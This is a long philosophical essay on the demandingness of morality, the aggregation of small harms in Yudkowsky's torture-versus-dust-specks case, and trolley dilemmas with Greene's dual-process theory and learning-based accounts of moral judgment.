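Unger showed that our verdicts on the car and the letter fit badly together, but we could resolve the inconsistency by changing either one. He trusted our reaction to the bleeding man and rejected our calm about the letter. One could say instead that blood and screaming make us overestimate what we owe. I think Unger chose correctly, since a person who drove away would find it hard to defend doing so however long she thought about it. But utilitarians who use this argument are relying on a vivid emotional reaction to someone close by, the kind of reaction they ask us to distrust in the surgeon's case.

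### Does morality ask too much?

Under the strong version, Anna has to give up holidays, concerts and probably the hope of raising children. Many philosophers say that no true moral theory could require this, an argument they call the demandingness objection.

Singer couldn't see why this should count against his position and not against our ordinary standards. Few of us will do everything we ought to do, but that doesn't show we needn't do it. He took more seriously Sidgwick's worry that people who hear impossible demands may stop obeying the possible ones. He answered that what people can manage depends largely on what those around them do and expect. A proposal to give away half one's income sounds absurd where a rich man who gives 5% counts as very generous. The worry might still justify asking the public for less than one thinks they owe, which Caplan suspects Singer of doing.

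Samuel Scheffler proposed a compromise in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). His agent-centred prerogative lets each person give her own interests extra weight, up to some multiple *M*. She may decline to help if

benefit to others ≤ *M* × cost to herself.

Suppose *M* is 100, and a child whom Anna saves will gain fifty good years. Anna's first gift of $5,500 reduces her well-being as much as losing a tenth of a year would. Since 100 × 0.1 = 10, which is less than 50, she has to give. Each further gift reduces her well-being by more than the last. Once the next $5,500 would reduce it by the equivalent of half a year, the two sides are equal (100 × 0.5 = 50) and she may stop. This fits how most of us think about sacrifice, but the theory doesn't determine what *M* should be.

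Shelly Kagan found a worse problem. Scheffler accepted the prerogative but rejected constraints, so his formula treats killing a child the same as letting one die. If Anna may let a child die to avoid losing a year's worth of well-being, she may also kill a child to avoid the same loss. Scheffler could add a constraint against killing, but he had argued that nobody had justified constraints.

In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan turned this into a general attack on options. Ordinary people say they may refuse to help when helping would require too great a sacrifice, but they don't accept that excuse for harming someone. They therefore need a separate defence of the constraint against harming, and Kagan argued that every available defence fails. Ross would probably not have been persuaded. Someone may be surer that she is allowed to keep her Saturdays free than of any premise in Kagan's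 argument, and on Ross's method her confidence counts as evidence against the argument.

David Sobel (2007) argued that people who raise the demandingness objection count what Anna loses if morality requires her to give, but ignore what the child loses if it doesn't. To treat only Anna's loss as a demand of morality, they must already believe that taking from her is worse than failing to help the child. They therefore can't use the objection to support that belief.

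### Doing one's share

Liam Murphy thought the problem was unfairness. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argued that promoting the good is a shared project, and that nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did their part. On his view, Anna does not have to make up for what other people fail to give.

Her share would be small. According to GiveWell, about seven in eight of the young children who die in poorer countries would live if death rates there fell to those of rich countries. That is 3.8 million children a year. At $5,500 each, saving them would cost about $21 billion, or $21 each for a billion well-off people. The real cost would be far higher, because deaths would become more expensive to prevent once the cheapest had been prevented, but even ten times as much is only $210 each a year.

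Murphy's view gives the wrong answer when two children are drowning in the pond and one of the two adults there walks off. The other adult has done her share once she has saved one child, so under Murphy's principle she may leave the second to die. Murphy suggested that we could still think badly of the character of anyone who did so. Most people will think she has to go back in. She can complain that the man who walked off treated her unfairly, but the child has done nothing to deserve the consequences.

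Some philosophers reply to the demandingness objection that commonsense morality can be extremely demanding too. A father in a famine has to feed his children before himself, and a ferry captain must stay aboard until the passengers are off. People who find ordinary morality gentle may just be lucky to live in safe, rich countries. So we cannot reject a duty just because it demands a great sacrifice, or we would have to reject these duties as well. The critic has to argue that the reasons for this particular sacrifice are too weak. She can point out that the captain took the job and the father has a special tie to his children, whereas Anna has promised nothing to anyone in Chad. That is a fair reply to the strong version, but you must save the child in the pond even though you have promised the child nothing.

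### How people choose charities

Commonsense morality treats giving to charity as optional, and psychologists have found that people treat giving effectively as optional too. In *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) say that for many people choosing a charity is more like choosing a restaurant than prescribing a treatment. They also cite preliminary evidence that people feel more obliged to be effective when nobody else can help, which is the situation of the passerby at the pond.

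In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Schubert and Caviola (2024) describe an experiment by Jonathan Berman and colleagues. Participants read that independent evaluators had rated arthritis research as the most effective of three kinds of medical research and cancer research as the least. Most still wanted to give to cancer research, and thought that was right for a donor, but they wanted the president of a research centre to choose arthritis. They seem to share Goodin's view that officials should be impartial while private people may act on their feelings.

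Donors also don't know how much their choice of charity matters. Americans and Oxford students guessed that the best charities for the world's poorest people save 1.5 to 2 times as many lives per dollar as an average one. Experts' typical answer was 100 times. When the Happier Lives Institute (2025) asked 1,999 Americans about charities of every kind and measured results in happiness, the median guess was 3 times. The institute itself gives two figures for how much more effective its top five charities are than typical British ones, 131 times and about 1,000 times, so the true ratio is uncertain, though clearly far above 3.

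Telling people the facts helps only somewhat. Schubert and Caviola asked people to divide $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one. Only 37% gave everything to the better charity. Among people who had learned of the hundredfold difference, 56% did, and the rest still split the money. Misinformation is therefore only part of the explanation. Donors also want to be fair to both causes, and their feelings barely grow with the number of people helped. Giving Multiplier's *We match donations to the charities of your choice* describes a scheme that uses the habit of splitting. It adds money to gifts that donors divide between a favourite charity and one that experts recommend.

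These findings weaken the defence that ordinary giving reflects a considered judgment that a hundredfold difference doesn't matter, because most people have never heard of the difference. The findings don't show that anyone has to give at all, but treating whether to give and where to give as separate questions leads to a puzzle. In a case by Joe Horton (2017), a building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both, and either way you will lose your arms. Most people would say you may stay outside. But if you go in, it seems wrong to save only one child when saving the other would do you no further harm. It follows that a person who isn't willing to save both should save neither, which is hard to believe. A donor who picks a charity she likes over one that would save a hundred times as many lives is in a similar position, and few people would advise her to keep her money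 instead.

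## Torture and dust specks: small harms, large numbers and consistency

In *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007), the American blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers to choose between one person being horribly tortured for fifty years and 3^^^3 people each getting one speck of dust in the eye.

The arrows are shorthand for repeated powers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of powers (3 to the 3 to the 3, and so on) with that many threes. A tower of four threes gives a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

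Each speck is barely noticeable, is gone in a blink and causes no further harm, such as a car crash. Neither outcome affects you personally. Most of the readers who answered chose the specks. They may not be typical, and Caviola and Greene say it is an open question how many people believe that small losses to many can never outweigh a great loss to a few.

Some readers probably refused the torture because torturing people is a terrible thing to do. That is a constraint on how we may act, and a person can accept it without thinking that the torture is the worse outcome. To set the constraint aside, suppose a disease causes the fifty years of agony, and you can either cure the patient or stop the specks. Anyone who would cure the patient no matter how many specks there were must disagree with utilitarians about how harms add up.

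### "Shut up and multiply"

Yudkowsky chose the torture. If a speck is bad at all, enough specks must be worse than any finite amount of agony. Even if fifty years of torture is a trillion trillion times as bad as one speck, 3^^^3 specks are still far worse, because 3^^^3 is vastly larger than a trillion trillion.

His slogan "shut up and multiply" means that when a choice involves large numbers or probabilities, we should work out the totals and ignore how the options feel. His example in *Feeling Moral* is a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. He says that most people take the certain 400, although the gamble saves 0.9 × 500 = 450 on average, but that most prefer the gamble when the same options are described as 100 certain deaths and a 10% chance of 500 deaths.

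Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a similar reversal in 1981, in an experiment that the psychologist Jonathan Baron describes in *Are Moral Judgments Rational?* (2025). Participants imagined a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the choice was between 400 certain deaths and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die, most chose the gamble. Both versions describe the same two options, so at least one of these preferences has to be a mistake.

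This supports multiplying lives by probabilities, but everyone in these examples faces the same harm, so it doesn't show that we can add up specks until they outweigh torture.

### The argument by small steps

The blog post *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives the best argument for adding up small harms, using the example of hot water. Sitting in water at 200 degrees Fahrenheit is torture. Each step cools the water by a hundredth of a degree and multiplies the number of people who have to sit in it by a hundred. The last row of the table continues the pattern down to 110 degrees, on the assumption that water at that temperature is merely unpleasant.

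| Step | Temperature (°F) | People in the water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 199.99 | 100 |
| 2 | 199.98 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 199.97 | 1,000,000 |
| … | … | … |
| 9,000 | 110.00 | 1 followed by 18,000 zeros |

The argument has two premises:

1. Every step makes things worse. Nobody could feel the difference in temperature, and a hundred times as many people are suffering.
2. If one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is also worse than the third. Philosophers call this transitivity.

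Step 1 is worse than step 0, and step 2 is worse than step 1, so step 2 is worse than step 0. If we repeat this 9,000 times, we conclude that a huge number of people in unpleasantly warm water is worse than one person in agony. Further steps take us from warm water to a speck in the eye. We won't run out of people, because even if each of a billion steps multiplied the number of people by 100,000, the total would have only about five billion digits.

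Neither premise mentions utilitarianism, and someone who believes in promises, rights and special obligations can accept both. Bentham's Bulldog names several philosophers, including Michael Huemer, who accept the conclusion but have no utilitarian sympathies.

Philosophers were discussing such arguments a decade before Yudkowsky's post. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, went from one death to many mutilations, and eventually through broken and sprained ankles to mild headaches. He concluded that some number of mild headaches is worse than a death. In 1996, Larry Temkin had used a similar series, based on an example by Stuart Rachels, to compare very long lives. The first contains two years of excruciating torture, the next contains four years of slightly milder torture, and so on, until the last contains nothing worse than a sore hangnail that never heals. Temkin thought that each life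 was worse than the one before, but that the life with the hangnail was still better than the one with excruciating torture, so he rejected transitivity.

Norcross replied that we can't trust our reaction to the hangnail. If the series has as many lives as Temkin suggested, the last life goes on for over 32 million years. Two years of that is the same proportion as 2.6 minutes of an eighty-year life, and a lifelong hangnail might well be worse than 2.6 minutes of torture. This is a good reply to Temkin, but it doesn't help Yudkowsky much, because one person lives through all 32 million years of the hangnail, while nobody suffers more than one speck.

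### Giving up transitivity

Norcross also showed a consequence of rejecting transitivity. In his example, a driver can send a runaway trolley down one of three tracks. On the first it will kill one person, on the second it will break a million people's legs, and on the third it will give ten billion people mild headaches. Doing nothing will cause all three. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whichever track he chooses, another would have been better.

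A person with such preferences is also easy to exploit. She would pay a penny to swap the broken legs for the death, another to swap the death for the headaches, and a third to swap the headaches for the broken legs. She would then have the outcome she started with and three cents less.

Temkin could accept all this, since an inconvenient view may still be true. He thought different things matter in different comparisons. When two pains are almost equally intense, we care about how much of each there is, but when one is torture and the other a hangnail, we care mainly about the torture.

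Giving up transitivity doesn't remove the puzzle, a point Bentham's Bulldog credits to the philosopher Theron Pummer. We can compare each row of the table directly with the single person at 200 degrees and ask whether enough people in water at the row's temperature would be worse. At 199.99 degrees the answer is surely yes. If it is no at 110, it has to change somewhere in between, and at that point a difference too small to feel determines whether any number of people could outweigh the one.

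### Harms that never add up

Other philosophers keep transitivity and reject one of the steps. Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, lives and value*, argues from an account of human well-being that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life. This has some appeal, because fifty years of torture prevents almost everything a person might want to do, whereas a speck interrupts nothing.

A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post suggested that perhaps no amount of mild discomfort can equal agony, just as a trillion low-frequency radio waves can't knock an electron out of an atom but one gamma ray can. However, enough radio waves together carry more energy than a gamma ray. The comparison supports the reader's view only if badness is more like the ability to dislodge an electron than like energy, which is what the two sides disagree about.

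This view needs a boundary somewhere on the scale of pain. If the boundary is at 150 degrees, then one person in water at 150 degrees is worse than any number of people in water at 149.99 for the same length of time. Dorsey's defenders can say that the boundary is vague, like the one between having a beard and not having one. That makes it less arbitrary, but they still have to say that at some steps down the scale, things may not get worse even though a hundred times as many people suffer almost exactly the same pain.

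Yudkowsky also objected that if torture is infinitely worse than specks, then even the tiniest chance of torture should outweigh every minor harm, and we would have no reason to think about minor harms at all. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Peter Norvig about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose first law forbids them to harm people or let people come to harm. If that law took strict priority, the robots would never obey the other two laws, because some slight risk to a person would always decide what they did.

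Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, used risk to reach his conclusion without a long series of steps:

1. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since that risk would kill five people on average.
2. It is better for five million people each to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for 24 hours.
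3. So it is better for one person to die than for five million people to have the headache.

People seem to accept the second premise whenever they drive to a chemist for painkillers. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006) gives the similar example of coal mining. Some miners will die horribly so that the rest of us can have electricity, but few people think we must give it up.

These examples weaken the claim that we never trade lives for convenience. But the driver gets painkillers in return for her small risk, and miners get wages for theirs, whereas the person who dies in the conclusion may get nothing. Norcross had earlier defended his view by comparing it to raising speed limits, and Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, calls the analogy dubious. A critic of the 1998 argument has to reject its first premise and say that five deaths by a fair lottery can be better than one certain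 death, which is hard to believe, though perhaps no harder than the conclusion.

### The transmitter room

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon thought that we shouldn't add up harms to different people in this way. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagined that equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. We can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, but millions of people are watching a World Cup match that has an hour to run. Scanlon thought that we must free Jones now, however many people are watching.

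If a billion viewers each miss fifteen minutes of the match, they lose more than 28,000 years of football in total. Scanlon would reply that no single person bears that loss. On his view, we have to be able to justify what we do to each person separately. Jones can complain of an hour of agony, while each viewer can complain of missing fifteen minutes at most.

This is the best defence of choosing the specks, because it explains why the number doesn't matter. It also fits how most of us would treat Jones, and we have experience of World Cup audiences but not of 3^^^3 people.

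But Scanlon thought that numbers matter when the harms are similar. He would presumably rescue a hundred people from water at 199.99 degrees before one person at 200, and ten thousand at 199.98 before the hundred. If he would also rescue the one person before any number at 110 degrees, his choices form a cycle, as Temkin's did. Philosophers who take this approach can answer that what we owe one person depends on who else needs help, so there is no fixed order. This means the arrival of a third group could change which of the first two we should save, even if we don't save the third. Someone who is sure that we should help Jones could accept this odd result.

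### Can we feel large numbers?

Bentham's Bulldog argues that the feeling against the torture answer is unreliable because human feelings don't grow in proportion to the numbers involved. The best-known evidence is a survey from the early 1990s, in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

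The survey is weaker evidence than people often assume. Exxon, which was facing claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, funded the work and stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable. The questionnaire also described the three numbers of birds as much less than 1% of the population, less than 1% and about 2%, so participants may have been responding to three small percentages. Some may also have named a sum they could afford to give to a good cause, rather than setting a price per bird. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson listed some thirty surveys in which people offered more money for larger benefits, though not necessarily in proportion.

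Yudkowsky cites better evidence in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*. Two Israeli psychologists asked people to contribute to a treatment that would save either one sick child or a group of eight. The treatment cost the same either way, but people gave far more for the one child. Yudkowsky concluded that the brain fails to multiply by eight. Hardly anyone would say on reflection that saving eight children is worth less than saving one of them.

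So we shouldn't choose the specks just because they feel less bad than torture. Our feelings about the torture may be just as unreliable as our feelings about the specks, since fifty years is more than 18,000 days and nobody can imagine them all. However, someone who agrees with Scanlon thinks that Jones comes first whether a thousand people are watching or a billion, so her view doesn't depend on a wrong estimate of the audience's size.

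### Baron and the vaccine

No real choice will involve 3^^^3 people, but Baron has argued since his 1994 article "Nonconsequentialist decisions" that ordinary moral rules also do damage in everyday life. He counts a rule as harmful if it leads people to choose an outcome that they themselves consider worse on the whole.

Suppose a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 5 in every 10,000 through side effects. In a country with a million children, vaccinating all of them would mean 500 fewer deaths. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Baron found that many people would refuse a vaccine of this kind and would oppose a law requiring it. This is omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to a smaller harm from acting.

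Baron thinks this is partly because of how people think about causes. In a later experiment he ran with Ritov, people were much more reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine caused deaths directly than when deaths happened because it failed to prevent the disease. Caviola and Greene add that some parents refuse because they expect to feel worse if the vaccine harms their child than if the disease does.

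The vaccine case is Baron's strongest. The surgeon's healthy patient is killed so that others can live, but every child has a better chance of surviving with the vaccine than without it. A parent who refuses it doubles the risk to her own child, apparently without protecting anyone.

His other cases are less clear. In a study of a large gasoline tax to reduce global warming, 48% of the people who would vote against the tax thought it would do more good than harm. Of these, 85% said the tax was unfair, and 75% said it would harm some people. They chose what they considered the worse outcome, so they failed Baron's test. But they contradicted themselves only if they believed that only the outcome matters, and people who reject a tax as unfair presumably don't believe that.

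The same problem arises when people share out organs. Participants had to divide a hundred livers between two groups of a hundred patients each. Patients had a 70% chance of surviving a transplant in the first group and a 30% chance in the second. Giving every liver to the first group would save 70 people, and dividing them equally would save 50. Most participants gave some livers to the second group. They may have misjudged what fairness is worth, but someone who knows that an equal division would save twenty fewer people and still prefers it is not confused.

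Some of Baron's examples do reveal a contradiction under any moral theory. He and Edward McCaffery asked people about the gap between the taxes of couples with and without children. When they called it a surcharge on childless couples, most people thought it should be smaller for poor couples and larger for rich ones. When they called the same gap a bonus for having children, most people wanted the opposite, and no tax system can satisfy both judgments.

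### Which belief has to go?

People who choose the specks are in a similar position if they also accept every small step and transitivity, because the three beliefs cannot all be true. They can become consistent by giving up any one of the three. Norcross gave up the belief about small harms, Temkin gave up transitivity and Dorsey gave up one of the steps.

Bentham's Bulldog tries to break the tie by arguing that we should trust general principles more than judgments about cases. If our intuitions about cases are right 90% of the time, a true principle that applies to a hundred cases will seem wrong in about ten of them, so one apparent counterexample is only weak evidence against it. But this argument doesn't settle much, because a false principle that holds in 99 cases out of a hundred would fit our intuitions almost as well. A general principle can fail in more places than a single judgment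 can, and the far end of a series of 9,000 steps is a likely place for it to fail.

Paul Gowder pointed out that utilitarianism rests on intuitions, just as the preference for the specks does. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that in morality "there is nothing else to argue from" and that a person without any intuitions would have no more of a moral outlook than a rock. He thought we should use some intuitions to correct others, and that intuitions about how to reach a goal are much less reliable than intuitions about which goals are worth reaching.

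But Yudkowsky kept the intuition that separate harms to two people are exactly twice as bad as one. This seems obvious for deaths, and even Scanlon would save two people rather than one. Scanlon denies it for specks, though, and Yudkowsky's evidence about birds and sick children does not show that Scanlon is wrong. The argument by small steps is a stronger objection, because Scanlon has to explain why he would save the larger group at every step but not at the end.

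## The man on the footbridge: the theory of two kinds of moral thinking

Most people would turn a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of five, but would not push a very large stranger off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. Psychologists call these the switch and footbridge cases. Most philosophers in the PhilPapers survey gave the same two answers.

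Torture and dust specks are very different harms, so someone might understandably refuse to add them up. Here, both cases involve a choice between one death and five, yet people judge them differently.

### What Foot and Thomson wanted to know

Foot and Thomson took it for granted that we may sometimes kill one person to save five and sometimes may not. They devised trolley cases to find the principle that separates the two kinds of case, rather than to test utilitarianism.

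Foot's 1967 article was about abortion. Catholic writers relied on the doctrine of double effect, which says that we may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Foot thought it worked better to distinguish the duty not to harm people from the duty to help them, which is less strict. Her tram driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he should kill as few people as possible, whereas a surgeon who spares her healthy patient kills nobody.

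Thomson replaced the driver with a passer-by. If the passer-by leaves the switch alone, she fails to save the five but kills nobody, just like someone who doesn't push the man off the footbridge. Yet most people think she may turn the trolley, so Foot's distinction can't explain why pushing the man seems so much worse.

Double effect explains these two cases better, but it has trouble with a third. The passer-by's plan would still work if the side track were empty, whereas the plan on the bridge needs the man's body. But Thomson also imagined a side track that loops back to the five, so the trolley will kill them anyway unless hitting the one man stops it. Turning the trolley here uses him as a means, yet most people still approve. In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about the original case and argued that the passer-by must not turn the trolley.

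### An alarm and a calculation

Joshua Greene, then finishing a doctorate in philosophy, asked what happens in people's heads when they answer. According to his dual-process theory, two kinds of process produce moral judgments and sometimes compete. The thought of shoving a man to his death sets off a quick negative emotion, which makes the act seem wrong. Slower, controlled reasoning compares the outcomes and favours saving the five. In the footbridge case, the emotion usually overrides the reasoning. Throwing a switch hardly triggers the emotion, so people's judgments in that case follow the reasoning.

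Greene calls the judgment that it is wrong to push the man "characteristically deontological" and the judgment that it is acceptable "characteristically utilitarian." These labels describe people's answers rather than their reasons, so someone who would push the man out of dislike gives the utilitarian answer without being a utilitarian.

Greene compared the conflict to the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. When the word "red" appears in green ink, they are slow to say "green" because they can't help reading the word. He expected the few people who approve of pushing to be slow too, because they have to overcome their first reaction.

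### The first brain scans

Greene and four colleagues (2001) tested the idea in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* by scanning nine undergraduates in each of two experiments. In the scanner, each student had up to 46 seconds to read each of 60 dilemmas and press a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

Brain scans are too noisy for researchers to compare responses to just two stories, so they needed a whole set of dilemmas like the footbridge and another like the switch. They had to guess which features mattered. They called a dilemma "personal" if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group by some means other than redirecting an existing threat. The personal set included taking one person's organs to save five and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The "impersonal" set included the switch case, but also keeping the money from a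 lost wallet. A third set covered everyday choices, such as whether to take a bus or a train.

The personal dilemmas produced more activity in three brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory, which holds information in mind while we use it. In the second experiment, which also recorded response times, students took longer to call a personal harm appropriate than inappropriate. There was no such difference for the impersonal dilemmas. Greene had predicted these results, and he said they answered the psychological puzzle but not the philosophical one.

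But the scans covered only eighteen students, and they compared kinds of dilemma, not kinds of answer. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the scans provided no evidence that people who approved of a killing used different parts of the brain from people who refused. Inferring an emotion from activity in a brain region is also risky when that region has several functions. Researchers now assign the "emotional" areas to the default mode network, which is active when our minds wander and, according to some recent evidence, when we hold details in memory.

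The dilemmas were also a poor test of the theory. Five professional philosophers reviewed a set that other researchers had adapted from Greene's and judged that only 48% of the personal dilemmas and 45% of the impersonal ones offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

### Why the response times misled

In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and three colleagues showed that the gap in response times came from a few dilemmas with obvious answers. In one, a young architect considers pushing his hated boss off a building. Nearly everybody says no at once, because killing the boss would save nobody.

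An example with invented numbers shows how such cases distort the average. Suppose 20 people answer ten dilemmas like the footbridge, and half of them approve each time. Every answer takes 7 seconds. They also answer ten dilemmas like the one about the boss, and everyone says no in 4 seconds. The 100 approvals average 7 seconds, and the 300 refusals average (100 × 7 + 200 × 4) ÷ 300 = 5 seconds. Approving looks two seconds slower, although in the footbridge dilemmas people approved and refused equally fast.

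Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted that the original effect was an artefact and said that his colleague Liane Young had already told him about the problem. He argued that the theory could still hold without the effect, since two processes could compete even if "personal" was a bad guess about what sets off the emotion.

He relied partly on a second scanning study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004). About forty people took part, and this time the researchers compared different answers to the same kind of dilemma. In one case, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of hidden villagers, including your baby, unless you smother the baby to stop its crying. When people approved of such killings, they showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area linked to reasoning and self-control.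 The anterior cingulate cortex, which may detect conflict between responses, was more active in hard personal dilemmas than in easy ones.

This was a better design, but it still relied on guessing what a brain area was doing. And one area that Greene's group associated with emotion was more active when people gave utilitarian answers. The researchers accepted that it was too simple to assign all utilitarian judgments to "cognition" and all the others to "emotion".

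### Looking for fives

Brain scans can show only that brain activity and answers are correlated, so in 2008 Greene and four colleagues tried to interfere with the reasoning. They gave 82 students dilemmas like the one about the crying baby. In half the trials, digits scrolled across the screen and the students had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. If utilitarian answers depend on controlled reasoning, the extra task should make them slower or rarer.

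Searching for fives slowed the students' utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones, which suggests that the search used up something only the utilitarian answers needed. But students gave just as many utilitarian answers with the second task as without it. The researchers suggested that students had been determined to push through the distraction. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* objected that this explanation makes sense only if the students already knew they wanted to reach a utilitarian answer.

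The magazine also gave a simpler possible explanation. The second task used a stream of digits, which may have made people who chose to save the larger group, and so cared about numbers, go back and check how many lives were at stake. People who refused to smother a baby had no need to check. Using letters or faces instead of digits would have avoided the problem.

Even without the digits, students who rarely gave utilitarian answers took longer over them than over the opposite answers, as the theory predicts. But students who often gave utilitarian answers gave them faster than the opposite ones. Greene suggested that some additional process speeds these people up. They may have a habit of answering that way.

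### Patients who would push

If a quick emotion stops most people from pushing the man, people who lack that emotion should be more willing to push him. Researchers can test this by studying patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. These patients often score well on intelligence tests but cannot use emotional reactions when making decisions. The best-known example is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman whose personality, by most accounts, changed greatly after he survived an iron rod going through his head in 1848.

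In 2007, Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues compared six patients with this damage to twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. In cases like the footbridge, the six patients gave far more utilitarian answers than either group, and Greene puts the difference at roughly fivefold. In cases like the switch, they answered much like the other two groups. They also rejected killings that would save nobody, so the damage had not made them indifferent to killing.

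Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues found a similar pattern in seven patients the same year. In 2005, Mario Mendez and colleagues had already tested 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that blunts emotion. About 60% of them would push the man, compared with about 20% of healthy people. According to Caviola and Greene, people with alexithymia, who have trouble recognising their own emotions, and some psychopaths also give more utilitarian answers.

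This is much stronger evidence than the scans, because these people's answers changed when their brains did. It is less clear what they had lost. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that seven patients with ventromedial damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, although accepting would have earned them money, so they were hardly calculating without emotion. Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza suggested that such patients lose guilt and compassion but keep their anger. On that view, they approve of pushing the man because they feel too little for him, and we don't need a separate reasoning process to explain their answer. Greene disagreed, because the patients still need some reason to prefer five lives to one.

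Damage to part of the amygdala, a small structure deep in each half of the brain that is best known for its role in fear, produces the opposite pattern. In 2022, Jack van Honk and colleagues reported on five people with Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic illness that had damaged the basolateral part of their amygdalas on both sides. These patients gave fewer utilitarian answers than healthy people, and refused to sacrifice one person even to save thousands. Greene's early theory placed the amygdala on the emotional side, so one might expect people without a working amygdala to push the man.

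Some patients with damage to the hippocampus, which we need to remember events and imagine new ones, show the same pattern, though the evidence conflicts. Caviola and Greene say that both groups describe their decisions as more emotional, and believe that both fall back on emotion because they have trouble working out what an act will lead to.

### Hands, poles and trapdoors

Greene had expected to replace his first guess about what triggers the alarm. In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues changed one detail of the footbridge case at a time and asked separate groups whether it was acceptable to kill the man.

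| How you kill the man | Who approved |
|---|---|
| You push him with your hands | 31% |
| You push him with a pole | 33% |
| You open a trapdoor under him, using a switch on the bridge | 59% |
| You open the trapdoor using a switch some way off | 63% |

Touching the man makes almost no difference, since people object to pushing him with a pole as much as with their hands. Distance also makes little difference, since people object less to dropping him with a switch even when the switch is right beside him. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers called personal force, meaning that the agent's own muscles produce the force that strikes the victim.

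Double effect cannot explain this, because all four versions use the man's body to stop the trolley. But intention still matters, because personal force made an act seem worse in these experiments only if the agent meant to use the victim. In another version, a man called Joe accidentally knocks somebody off the bridge while running to reach a switch. The Psychologist reports that participants judged him less harshly than when he pushed the victim on purpose.

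Even so, about four in ten people objected to the trapdoor. In *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016), Greene listed other reactions that personal force doesn't explain. For example, people dislike firing a fake gun at someone, even though pulling a trigger is more like throwing a switch than pushing.

Most of the early participants were American. Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments in 45 countries on every inhabited continent. In the part about personal force, 7,744 people rated the trolley case and a similar case set on a speedboat, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). People in Western, Eastern and Southern countries all thought it worse to kill by muscular force. The combined effect of force and intention was clear in Western countries, but the evidence from the other two groups was inconclusive and depended on which participants the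 researchers excluded.

Children everywhere push each other, and adults everywhere tell them off for it, so people may learn their aversion to violent pushing rather than being born with it.

### Learning that pushing is bad

In separate papers in 2013, the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett proposed that the two kinds of moral thinking are two ways of learning what to do. They took the idea from research on how animals and computers learn from rewards and punishments.

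Model-free learning attaches a value directly to an act based on how well the act has turned out before, without recording why. Model-based learning builds a picture of which acts cause which results and uses it to predict what will happen this time.

Experiments on rats show the difference. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food sicken it. A rat with a little training stops pressing, because it expects food it no longer wants. After long training, many rats keep pressing anyway. Pressing the lever has itself acquired a positive value, which doesn't drop when the food loses its value.

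A simple rule describes how an act acquires its model-free value:

new value = old value + *a* × (result − old value)

Here *a* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a child starts with no view about pushing people, so the value of pushing is 0. Each time she pushes another child, the tears and the scolding count as −10 for her, and *a* is 0.2. After the first push the value is 0 + 0.2 × (−10 − 0) = −2. After the second it is −2 + 0.2 × (−10 + 2) = −3.6. After ten pushes it is about −8.9. Over the same years she presses thousands of light switches and lift buttons without making anyone cry, so the value of pressing a switch stays near 0.

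Years later she stands on the footbridge. Her model-based system predicts the results and counts the deaths, while her model-free system supplies the value she learned as a child.

| Act | Model-free value | Deaths the model-based system predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −8.9 | 1 |
| Don't push him | 0 | 5 |
| Turn the trolley with the switch | 0 | 1 |
| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 5 |

Turning the trolley saves a net four lives and has no bad history, so she turns it. Pushing the man saves as many, but the habit counts against it. Suppose each life saved adds 2 to the value of an act. Pushing then gains 4 × 2 = 8, which is less than the habit's 8.9, so she refuses. If there were six people on the track, pushing would gain 5 × 2 = 10 and she would push. Opening a trapdoor with a switch has almost no bad history, which fits the higher approval for that version.

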